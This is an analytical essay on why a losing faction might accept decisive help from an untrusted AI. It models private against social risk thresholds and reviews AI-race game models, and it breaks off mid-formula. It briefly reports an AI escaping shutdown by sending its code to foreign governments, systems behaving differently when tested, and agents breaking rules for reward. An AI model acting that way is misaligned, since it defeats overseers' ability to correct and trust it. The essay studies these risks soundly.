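# Who bears the cost of catastrophe when a faction enlists an AI it does not trust

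## What a losing faction gains, what it risks, and who bears each cost

A group that is losing a war, a political struggle or a commercial contest can sometimes save itself by taking help from a party it does not trust. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have considered the case where the helper is an AI that is strong enough to turn defeat into victory but may have aims of its own. If the group refuses and loses, it bears most of the loss itself. If it accepts and the AI then acts against humanity, the harm also falls on the rival, on people who had no part in the conflict, and on people not yet born. The question is how far that difference pushes the group towards accepting, and what anyone could do about it.

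Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) describes one way the offer might arise. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than human experts in almost every respect, would have reason to prepare a fallback in case its makers shut it down. It could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, ideally ones with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise them world domination if they built a second copy and gave it access to all their strategic resources. Gloor lists this among several possible strategies and does not forecast it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats the scenario when discussing competition between the United States and China. But even a government on the brink of defeat, which might seem to have "little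 to lose", still has its citizens' lives to lose, and one can calculate how much that should hold it back.

A faction may already have a capable AI and have to decide whether to let it run the war, even if the AI never approaches the faction. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought between great powers, time pressure and scarce resources could lead a side to deploy AI that nobody has made safe, or to give it more authority than it would get in peacetime. They call this the most speculative of the three dangers they study. It depends on such groups getting highly capable systems, perhaps through openly released models. The pressure could also have the opposite effect, because a commander for whom one malfunction means disaster may prefer a slower system that works.

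A *faction* is any group that makes decisions as a unit and can be defeated by a rival, such as a state, a party to a civil war, a political movement, or a company. Treating a faction as a single decision-maker is a simplification, because leaders and the people they lead may stand to lose different things.

An *untrusted AI* is a system that can give decisive help but whose aims its human users suspect may conflict with human interests. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about a system that harms people without malice, as a by-product of its goals, for instance by using up resources that people need. They also give reasons why a faction would find it hard to settle its doubts. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so good conduct in training leaves the underlying goal largely unknown. Frontier systems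 can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes they act differently as a result. Some have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, for which Rendall and colleagues cite the reports that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This evidence doesn't show that the particular AI on offer is dangerous, but it does mean that a faction cannot rule out the danger by watching the AI behave well for a few months.

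An *AI catastrophe* is an outcome in which the AI disempowers or kills people on all sides. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the steps that would lead there: some AI systems become capable enough to pose the danger, some of those develop goals at odds with human goals, they seek power to achieve those goals, and their power-seeking ends in human disempowerment. Kempkey and colleagues use the term "loss of control" more broadly, for AI systems that act with substantial autonomy on objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. A faction could lose control of its AI in that sense and suffer only a failed campaign, but the choice here depends on the worst case, in which the damage reaches everybody.

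### A loss that does not divide

In economics, an *external cost* is the part of an action's expected harm that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Factory smoke is the usual example, because the owner decides how much to burn and the neighbours suffer most of the harm. Smoke is also a *public bad*, meaning that one person's exposure to it does not reduce anyone else's.

An AI catastrophe is an extreme public bad, because harm to one person does not reduce the harm to anyone else. If it killed everyone, a faction with one per cent of the world's population would lose all its members, and the rest of humanity would not absorb any of that loss. Even a faction that cares only about its own people therefore has all of them at stake.

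The faction bears only 1 per cent of the total loss in a catastrophe. The other 99 per cent falls on outsiders, and a faction that considers only its own people ignores it. A larger outside world therefore increases the loss to everyone else without reducing the faction's own.

### The running example

Suppose that faction A and its rival B have 80 million people each, in a world of 8 billion. Let the loss of all of A's people count as 1. Defeat by B is bad for A but not as bad as that, and the example sets its cost at d = 0.5, half as bad as losing everyone. (This ratio measures A's enmity towards B, that is, how bad A finds B's victory relative to a catastrophe.) An AI catastrophe kills everyone on Earth. If one counts each life elsewhere the same as a life in A, the losses fall like this:

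| | Faction A | Rival B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 million | 80 million | 7.84 billion |
| Loss if B defeats A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss in an AI catastrophe | 1 | 1 | 98 |

If A won, B would lose something too. A leaves that loss out of its own calculation because it falls on B.

Without the AI, faction A has an 80 per cent chance of defeat (p0 = 0.8). With the AI's help, that chance falls to 20 per cent (p1 = 0.2) if no catastrophe follows. The help also brings a probability r of catastrophe, which depends on more than how much A suspects the AI's aims. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI's aims conflict with human interests, and a 50 per cent chance that an AI with such aims would succeed in carrying them out, then r is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent.

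If A refuses, its expected loss is the chance of defeat times the cost of defeat:

p0 × d = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If A accepts, there are two branches. With probability r the catastrophe comes and A loses 1. With probability 1 − r it does not come, and A is left with the smaller chance of an ordinary defeat:

r × 1 + (1 − r) × p1 × d = r + (1 − r) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9r

Accepting lowers A's expected loss as long as the second quantity is below the first:

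r + (1 − r) × p1 × d < p0 × d

Gathering the terms in r on the left gives

r × (1 − p1 × d) < d × (p0 − p1)

and dividing through gives the *private threshold*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which accepting help still lowers the faction's own expected loss:

r* = d(p0 − p1) / (1 − p1·d) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3

A accepts help at any risk below one third, so it would accept help from the AI just described, which it thinks is as likely as not to have hostile aims.

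The fraction's numerator is what the AI's help is worth to A if there is no catastrophe, which is a 60-point cut in the chance of defeat times the loss from defeat. The denominator is what a catastrophe adds to A's losses. It adds 0.9 rather than 1 because, even with the AI's help and no catastrophe, A would still expect to lose 0.1 through ordinary defeat.

The formula also shows why the restaurant-bill reading is wrong. If A bore only one-hundredth of the loss from its own destruction, it would lose 0.01 in a catastrophe, which is less than the 0.1 it expects to lose with safe help from the AI. A would then prefer help that was certain to kill everyone to help that was perfectly safe, and no faction that values its members' lives reasons like that. When A counts its own destruction in full, accepting help at r = 10 per cent cuts its expected loss from 0.4 to 0.19, so accepting still looks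 very attractive. But that risk also means an expected 8 million deaths in A and 792 million outside it. The social threshold, which counts everyone's losses, is therefore far below A's threshold of one third.

Others have reached the same conclusion without a formula. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) imagines military leaders who put the chance of losing control over weaponised superhuman AI at 10 per cent, and the chance of losing a war without it at 99 per cent. It argues that rational leaders may take the 10 per cent risk, because the parties to a conflict often see it as a struggle for existence. With p0 raised to 0.99 and everything else as in the example, the private threshold is about 44 per cent, well above the risk these leaders face. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more guarded. It says that in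 military conflict or especially bad competition, some actors may knowingly accept a "non-trivial (though probably not overwhelming)" risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment, and notes that many people have risked their lives for national strength, victory or a cause. A risk of one third could count as not overwhelming, and it comes from mid-range inputs, with a faction that regards defeat as only half as bad as annihilation.

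The private threshold also depends on how much the AI could help. If it could only bring A to even odds (p1 = 0.5), the threshold would drop to 20 per cent. If it could guarantee victory (p1 = 0), the threshold would rise to its maximum of 40 per cent, because A expects to lose only 0.4 by refusing. The most powerful AI is not necessarily A's best choice, however, because r and p1 are unlikely to move independently. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is greatest. They are writing about a state racing to build its own system, but the point also applies to a faction choosing a helper. Going from even odds to certain victory raises the risk A can tolerate by 20 points, but if the more powerful AI is more than 20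 points likelier to cause a catastrophe, its risk can exceed A's threshold.

### What the example takes for granted

This analysis depends heavily on three assumptions, one of which is that catastrophe spares nobody. If an AI disempowered people without killing them, or killed only some, A's loss would be less than 1. If half of A's people could expect to survive, the private threshold would rise from one third to three quarters. Delay has a similar effect on a decider who cares less about distant losses, and AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) notes that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that led to it. The view that a faction's interest in its own survival restrains it enough relies heavily on this assumption, since the restraint is only as strong as the faction's belief that its own people will die,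 and soon enough to matter to it. Those who think factions accept too much risk can challenge the view on this point, for example where leaders expect to be among the survivors.

The example also assumes that refusal leaves no AI risk, which would be false if B or a third party were likely to use an equally dangerous system whatever A did. AI Impacts makes the general point that people who believe others will take a harmful action anyway see less harm in taking it first. Suppose that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe remains even if A refuses. A's expected loss from refusing is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and A will tolerate a total risk of up to 40 per cent by accepting. Carlsmith describes how this can reinforce itself, with each side's risk-taking giving the other a reason to take more risk or drop out. People who hold that defeat can be as bad as catastrophe can use this objection, because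 a victorious rival might later take the same gamble with its own AI.

Finally, A counts only its own losses. Those who think factions accept too much risk mostly agree that factions behave this way, but they object to it as a rule for deciding because it gives no weight to the 7.92 billion people outside A. Defenders of self-interested restraint can reply that the rule does little harm as long as A's own people are fully exposed, or that real people do care somewhat about outsiders.

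The remaining disagreement is over the value of d. Setting it at 0.5 treats defeat as a grave loss that most of A's people could still survive. Those who argue that defeat can be as bad as catastrophe would set d much closer to 1, which raises the private threshold steeply.

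## The case that factions accept too much risk because others bear most of it

If the risk of catastrophe is one in four, accepting the AI's help still reduces faction A's expected loss from 0.4 to 0.325. But it raises the expected loss of people outside the war from zero to 24.5 units, or almost 2 billion lives. Those who think factions accept too much risk object to this trade-off, even if A has weighed its own losses correctly.

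Katja Grace made the general argument in a page that AI Impacts published in 2022. She argues that a person can strongly want humanity to survive and still have good personal reasons to deploy an AI system they believe could end it. This happens when the benefit to the person is real, when the catastrophe is only a risk or lies far off, and when the person does not value humanity's survival radically more than everything else they care about. She imagines a developer deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, who sees a 1 per cent chance that it threatens humanity. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career. If humanity's future is worth ten careers to this person, a 1 per cent risk to it counts for only a tenth of a career. To give up a whole career over that risk, the developer would have to value humanity's future at a hundred careers or more.

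Grace doubts that many people do, and points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. She concludes that anyone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) starts from a similar observation that arms races push governments to take risks that fall on their adversaries' citizens as well as their own. The running example shows how much more risk a faction would take.

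### The limit that counts everybody

The social threshold depends on one number that A could ignore, namely what defeat costs B. Let it be 0.3, somewhat less than the 0.5 that defeat costs A. If A refuses the AI's help, A loses the war with probability 0.8 and B loses it with probability 0.2, so the two sides together expect to lose

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46

If A accepts and no catastrophe follows, the odds reverse:

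0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34

A catastrophe costs 100 units. Accepting therefore lowers the world's expected loss only if

100r + 0.34(1 − r) < 0.46

which gives

r < 0.12 / 99.66 ≈ 0.12 per cent

Safe help from the AI spares the two sides a net 0.12 units, equivalent to 9.6 million lives. A catastrophe kills 8 billion people, so a risk of about one in 830 cancels the benefit. A's private threshold of one third is about 277 times as high.

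Nearly all of that gap comes from the 99 units of catastrophic loss that A ignores. If A counted those units but still counted only its own losses from the war, its limit would fall to 0.3 / 99.9, or 0.30 per cent, 111 times lower than before.

The rest of the gap comes from the war. A counts its own defeat in full, but when A is defeated, B escapes defeat. Moving the defeat from A to B therefore saves 0.2 units overall, not the 0.5 that A counts. This reduces the value of the AI's help from 0.3 to 0.12 and lowers the limit by a further factor of 2.5. This correction is small compared with the other, but it could reduce the limit to zero by itself. If defeat harmed B as much as it harms A, the AI's help would only change which 80 million people suffered, which would not justify any risk of catastrophe.

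A might object that outsiders also have a stake in who wins, since A believes it is fighting for everyone's freedom. But one third would be the right limit for the whole world only if the outsiders would lose about 50 of their 98 units when B won, which would make B's victory roughly as bad for each of them as for a member of A.

Near-certain defeat does not help A's case much either. The imagined military leaders face a 99 per cent chance of defeat and would run a 10 per cent risk of losing control, which is well below their private limit. But even with defeat that likely, the social threshold is still only 0.16 per cent, and they exceed it about sixtyfold.

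In practice, a limit of 0.12 per cent is close to a ban on untrusted help. If an AI with hostile aims had an even chance of carrying them out, A would have to be more than 99.7 per cent sure that its aims were harmless. AI researchers are much less confident than that about advanced AI in general. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, cites a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and others, in which the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was put. Those researchers were not judging an AI that offers its services to a losing army. But if the risk in A's case were close to their estimates, A would accept the help, and a decision-maker who counted everyone would refuse it.

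Even a little concern for outsiders greatly reduces the risk A will accept. Suppose that A gives every loss outside its own ranks 1 per cent of the weight it gives its own. Because there are so many outsiders, A's limit falls by half, from 33 per cent to about 16. With a weight of 10 per cent, it falls to 2.6 per cent, which is still more than twenty times the risk A would accept if it counted everyone equally. Grace makes the same point about people who care a good deal about humanity.

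### People not yet born

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later births. The speaker in the Australian Treasury lecture contrasts two views that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished on whether to count the people who would have been born. On the total view, an outcome's value depends on the total amount of wellbeing, so extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed by that. The speaker prefers the total view, arguing that lives worth living surely have some value.

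Someone who counts future people must decide how much weight to give those in the distant future. Economists usually discount later benefits by 3 to 5 per cent a year. The lecture gives a reason not to discount lives this way: at 5 per cent, one person alive today outweighs 8 billion people living 500 years from now.

To see how this affects the social threshold, suppose that 100 million people would be born every year if humanity survived, that each counts as one life before discounting, and that the war does not affect them. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, these births count as much as 2 billion present lives. At 0.1 per cent, they count as much as 100 billion, roughly the number of people who have lived so far.

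| Whose losses count | Cost of a catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Faction A | 1 | 33% |
| A and B | 2 | 7.2% |
| Everyone alive | 100 | 0.12% |
| Everyone alive, plus future births discounted at 5% a year | 125 | 0.096% |
| Everyone alive, plus future births discounted at 1% a year | 225 | 0.053% |
| Everyone alive, plus future births discounted at 0.1% a year | 1,350 | 0.009% |

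Counting future generations can lower the limit more than tenfold or hardly at all, depending on the discount rate. The claim that factions accept too much risk does not depend on counting them, because the gap between A's limit and the limit for everyone alive is already enormous. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can accept the argument up to the table's third row.

Future people also matter because they can do nothing to influence A. Living outsiders could threaten A with sanctions or war, or try to buy it off. At a risk of one in four, A gains only 0.075 by accepting, while B and the rest of the world together lose about 24.9, more than 300 times as much. Any payment worth slightly more than 0.075 to A would persuade it to refuse and leave the others far better off. Living people might fail to arrange this, because each government would like another to pay (the lecture describes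 human survival as a global public good, which tempts governments to free-ride). People not yet born, as the speaker says, cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate the living for protecting them. They depend on someone alive choosing to speak to A for them.

### A race in which the size of the ruin drops out

In the example so far, the danger arises only if A accepts. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race between two players who are both about to take a dangerous step. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they take that step, even though each player counts its own ruin in full.

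The two players are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all the cognitive work that humans do. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The prize is worth V. With probability π the system is safe, and π rises with the time spent on safety research. If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a ruin that costs it D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. The expected payoffs are:

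Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D. A player that compares leading with following subtracts one payoff from the other, and this term disappears. It prefers to lead once

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in that condition. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*. For comparison, Tan works out when the leader would expect to gain from deploying at all, which requires

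V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

and when a social planner who adds the two players' payoffs together would deploy:

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that the investment costs 1, the system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, the winner takes everything (S = 0) and each player loses 100 if ruin occurs. Deployment then starts when the prize reaches 1.1, although the leader breaks even only at 12.2 and the planner would wait until 23.3.

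When the prize is between 1.1 and 12.2, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the *suicide region*. At a prize of 5, the leader's expected payoff is 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, which is still better than the follower's −10. Both players would get zero if neither deployed, but neither believes that outcome is available. If the loss from ruin were 200 instead of 100, deployment would still start at 1.1, but the leader's break-even point would rise to 23.3, doubling the width of the suicide region. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by convincing the players that ruin is worse than they had thought, unless it also led to rules that changed their payoffs.

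Greater fear of ruin can even speed up the race when a player trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. It believes that leading reduces the risk of ruin by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 if ruin is a loss of 100. That outweighs the investment cost of 1, so the player would deploy its system even if doing so brought no prize. If both players think this way, each believes it is protecting the world, and at least one is wrong about whose system is safer. Tan thinks the heads of several leading AI companies have reasoned this way in explaining why they joined the race.

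The planner in this model is a weak standard because it counts only the two players. In the running example, a planner who counted only A and B would accept a risk of 7.2 per cent, sixty times the limit for a planner who counted everyone alive. If each of Tan's players had 1 per cent of the world's population, and everyone else stood to lose as much per head, a planner who counted everyone would wait for a prize of about 1,110 instead of 23.3. Tan uses the two-player figure to calculate what penalty for the leader, or share for the follower, would remove the distortion, so those results also leave out bystanders.

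### What the cancellation requires

The ruin term cancels because the follower faces the same risk as the leader. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state considering a first strike can wait instead, and both sides survive as long as each can credibly threaten to retaliate. Waiting is then worth about zero, with no expected ruin to subtract, so the ruin term does not cancel. With the same numbers as before, the state would strike only for a prize above 12.2.

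Faction A's choice is more like the standoff if refusing means that nobody uses a dangerous AI. It is more like the AGI race if B would use one anyway. Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that B will use an equally dangerous AI if A refuses, and assume that B will not use one if A accepts. With A's odds in the war unchanged, refusing now costs A an expected 0.4 + 0.6qr, and A accepts if

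r < 0.3 / (0.9 − 0.6q)

The same change to the social calculation gives the right-hand column below.

| Chance that B uses an equally dangerous AI if A refuses | A's limit | Limit counting everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.24% |
| 90% | 83% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Full cancellation occurs only in the bottom row, where B is certain to act. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that B would hold back, A's own limit falls to 83 per cent and the limit for everyone alive falls to 1.2 per cent.

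In the bottom row the two limits are the same, because A adds nothing to the world's risk by accepting. Someone who controlled only A but cared equally about all 8 billion people would accept too. The problem there is that the two sides have failed to stop together, and Tan's planner does better only because it decides for both of them. Making A care about the rest of humanity would therefore help a great deal in the first three rows but not at all in the fourth.

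The argument that a rival "will do it anyway" also holds only if A's acceptance prevents B's gamble. If B will use its own AI whatever A does, and the two systems are separate dangers, A's AI adds to the risk from B's. A's limit for that added risk goes back to exactly one third, and the limit for everyone alive goes back to 0.12 per cent, however likely B is to act. This problem does not arise in Tan's race, because the game ends as soon as one player deploys. In a real war, a rival might respond to an AI-assisted offensive by turning to an AI of its own.

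Tan assumes the rival will keep accelerating, since the race is already under way. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, which covers the choice before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, similarly argues that the race to superintelligence between the United States and its rivals is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it can rely on the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does.

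*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out how much depends on that reliance. In its model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each improvement raises the chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. A firm can stop at any time but cannot restart, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the prospect of shared ruin keeps them from going beyond the point at which the risk from further development outweighs the extra profit a firm could earn if its rival stood still. If another month's work would raise profits by 2 per cent, for example, that point comes when the month's risk of disaster reaches 2 per cent. A firm that reaches it can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

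This restraint weakens when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. Each firm would then like the other to stop first, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster. When a firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and with high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Faster detection does not always help, because it also makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped more attractive.

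Tan's result therefore holds at one end of a range, where a player is sure its rival will go ahead. There is a little evidence that AI companies aren't quite at that end. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, though he thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. But remarks at a conference don't bind the companies. And even the restrained firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model weigh the danger only against their own profits, so they may stop long after the point that would suit everybody else.

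### The most reckless contender sets the risk

A cautious faction may also bear the consequences of another faction's choice. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models contenders who each decide how tightly to restrain a powerful technology. In the model, looser restraint makes a contender stronger, but beyond some point, which nobody knows in advance, the technology destroys everyone. The contender with the loosest restraint determines whether the world passes that point.

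A more careful contender faces the same danger as the least careful one but has weaker technology. It therefore loosens its restraint to match, which raises its chance of winning without adding to the risk. In equilibrium, all contenders choose the same level of restraint, and the one that values victory most determines how loose that level can be. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness is always another equilibrium, because a contender gains nothing by keeping its restraint once its rivals have dropped all of theirs.

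Polborn states when a given level of restraint can last. Let v be the value of victory to the most reckless contender, on a scale where losing but surviving counts as 0 and catastrophe as −1. Let N be the number of contenders, and let α measure how strongly the contest favours the stronger side. When α is near zero, the winner is practically drawn by lot, and when it is very large, the strongest nearly always wins. A level of restraint below total recklessness can last only if

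αv(N − 1) / (N² + Nv) ≤ ε

Here ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restraint loosens by 1 per cent. The left side measures the most reckless contender's gain from slightly looser restraint, and the right side measures the danger. With two contenders, v = 0.1 and α = 3, the left side is 0.071. Restraint can therefore last only if loosening it by 1 per cent cuts the chance of survival by at least 0.071 per cent.

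In Polborn's numerical example, the risk grows in a straight line as restraint loosens, and victory is worth only a tenth as much as catastrophe costs. The formula gives these probabilities of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium:

| How strongly strength decides the contest | Two contenders | Ten contenders |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately (α = 3) | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Very strongly (α = 30) | 42% | 21% |

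A developer with no rival would take no risk. If two evenly matched rivals both stayed safe, each would have an even chance at a prize worth 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.05. In the worst case in the table, they drive each other's expected payoff down to about −0.39.

Two contenders do worse than ten because each has more to gain from loosening restraint. A little extra strength is more likely to win a contest against one rival than against nine, while a contender's own destruction is just as bad for it in either case ("dead is dead", as Polborn writes). With ordinary pollution, by contrast, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the damage as the number of polluters grows, and so pollutes more.

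The factions in the running example can be placed on Polborn's scale. A finds defeat half as bad as catastrophe, so for A the step from defeat to victory is as large as the step from defeat to catastrophe, and v is 1. For B, whose defeat costs it 0.3, v is about 0.43. If both cared as little about victory as B does, they would run a 21 per cent risk when α is 3. A's greater stake raises the risk to 33 per cent for both of them, and for everyone else. (That this equals A's private threshold is a coincidence.)

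Polborn's finding that two contenders are the most dangerous number holds only if v is no more than 1, which in the running example means that the most reckless contender finds defeat no more than half as bad as catastrophe. With greater enmity, a third contender can raise the risk. If the most reckless contender finds defeat three quarters as bad as catastrophe, the risk is 47 per cent with two contenders and 50 per cent with three.

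Polborn later co-developed a model with the opposite result. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas in the 2025 model restraint requires no direct sacrifice. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms spend more of it on speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to bring disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that each firm races because the others are racing and it would suffer the catastrophe even if it stayed out. This reasoning is close to Tan's and likewise depends on rivals who will not stop.

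Neither model is based on observations of real contests, so neither can show whether a war with many factions is more dangerous than a war with two. The answer seems to depend on what a faction must give up to be cautious. Extra rivals may do little harm if a faction can make its AI safer by giving it less authority, as in Polborn's earlier model, but each new rival is likely to increase the danger if safety takes time and money that the faction could have spent on winning.

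## The case that a faction's own survival is restraint enough

In June 2024 Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, released *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide to AI risk for donors. It compared AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers, because they profit while society suffers the harm. Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnes had posted a summary. He pointed out that if AI could end humanity, it threatens its developers too, so he thought it unclear whether fully rational, fully informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously.

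Barnett accepted that AI has external costs, but thought it was like other technologies in this respect, except that its good and bad effects will both be large. He thought the main danger was a *knowledge problem*, meaning that the long-term effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict, so developers may act unwisely out of ignorance.

The remedy depends on whether the faction has misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and accepted it anyway. Suppose that faction A puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent when it is really 50. A accepts the AI's help because it expects this to cut its loss from 0.4 to 0.145, but its expected loss actually rises to 0.55. A would refuse without any fine if it knew the true risk, so it has good reason to pay for research. Barnett accordingly suggested investigating how AI is likely to unfold. If A instead correctly believes that the risk is 25 per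 cent, it still accepts, and further research changes nothing because A has not mistaken its own interests. Preventing this would require changing those interests, for instance through a tax or a regulation with a similar effect. Barnett thought large external costs might call for such measures.

Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may drown along with everybody else. She also warned that a player's payoffs can differ from society's. How much the danger restrains a faction depends on what it stands to gain and how likely catastrophe is.

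### When a state would pause for its own sake

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, built a model in which fear for its own future can stop a state from racing. Two states compete to develop artificial superintelligence, and each decides once whether to race or to pause while it makes its work as safe as possible. A state's payoffs are:

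Safe win: 1

Safe loss: 1 − W

Catastrophe: −C

The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. It can exceed 1, so a state may fear catastrophe far more than it wants victory. Enmity equals W / (1 + C). In a winner-takes-all contest, if Faction A finds defeat half as bad as catastrophe, its C would be 1.

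One state, the frontrunner, leads the other, the *laggard*, by a capability gap Δ. If both race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ stands for technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a lead guarantees victory. A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 on the scale that measures Δ, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI. A state that pauses and still wins never causes a catastrophe.

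Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In the large survey by Grace and others, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 per cent. The model requires an estimate of how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing, which neither survey covered.

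The model yields four situations:

| Situation | Frontrunner | Laggard | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Races | Races | C is low, especially when the two are close |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to | C is higher, but each still fears being the only one to pause |
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | C is so high that racing is not worth it |
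| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The frontrunner has a comfortable lead and C is moderate |

For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a mutual pause is stable under the formulas once C reaches 1.6, meaning that neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Once C reaches 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Keeping W at 1 and doubling σ lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the contest.

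Subversion most closely resembles the situation of a losing faction. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and both sides pause, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time. Racing alone raises that to 38 per cent, but the laggard loses control in 15 per cent of those victories, which exposes the world to a 5.7 per cent risk of catastrophe. The laggard prefers this gamble whenever C is below about 3.6, that is, whenever it finds defeat more than 22 per cent as bad as catastrophe. The frontrunner, which still wins 62 per cent of the time against a racing laggard, pauses once C passes 1.4.

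The factions in the running example fit this pattern if B is the frontrunner with that lead. Defeat is 0.3 times as bad as catastrophe for B, so its C is about 2.3 and it pauses. A has a C of 1 and races. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains B, which expects to win anyway, but not A, which needs the AI. The risk A takes is almost fifty times the limit that would apply if everyone alive were counted.

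Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a mutual pause may be closer than commonly assumed, because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to open letters from researchers, polls in which many Americans say they worry about extinction, and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. Most of this evidence could equally reflect a belief that catastrophe has become likelier, and the model holds that likelihood fixed, though it matters a good deal. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, and added correspondingly less speed, evenly matched states would need a C of 2.9, not 1.6, before a mutual pause became stable. Roussel and colleagues also note that a government facing an election may favour short-term decisions over the nation's long-term interest, so even a correct estimate of C might not determine what it does.

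### Restraint that depends on the rival

The RAND model has a simpler condition for stable restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost when AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is stable if that cost exceeds

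(0.5 − x) × (payoff to the first country − payoff to the second)

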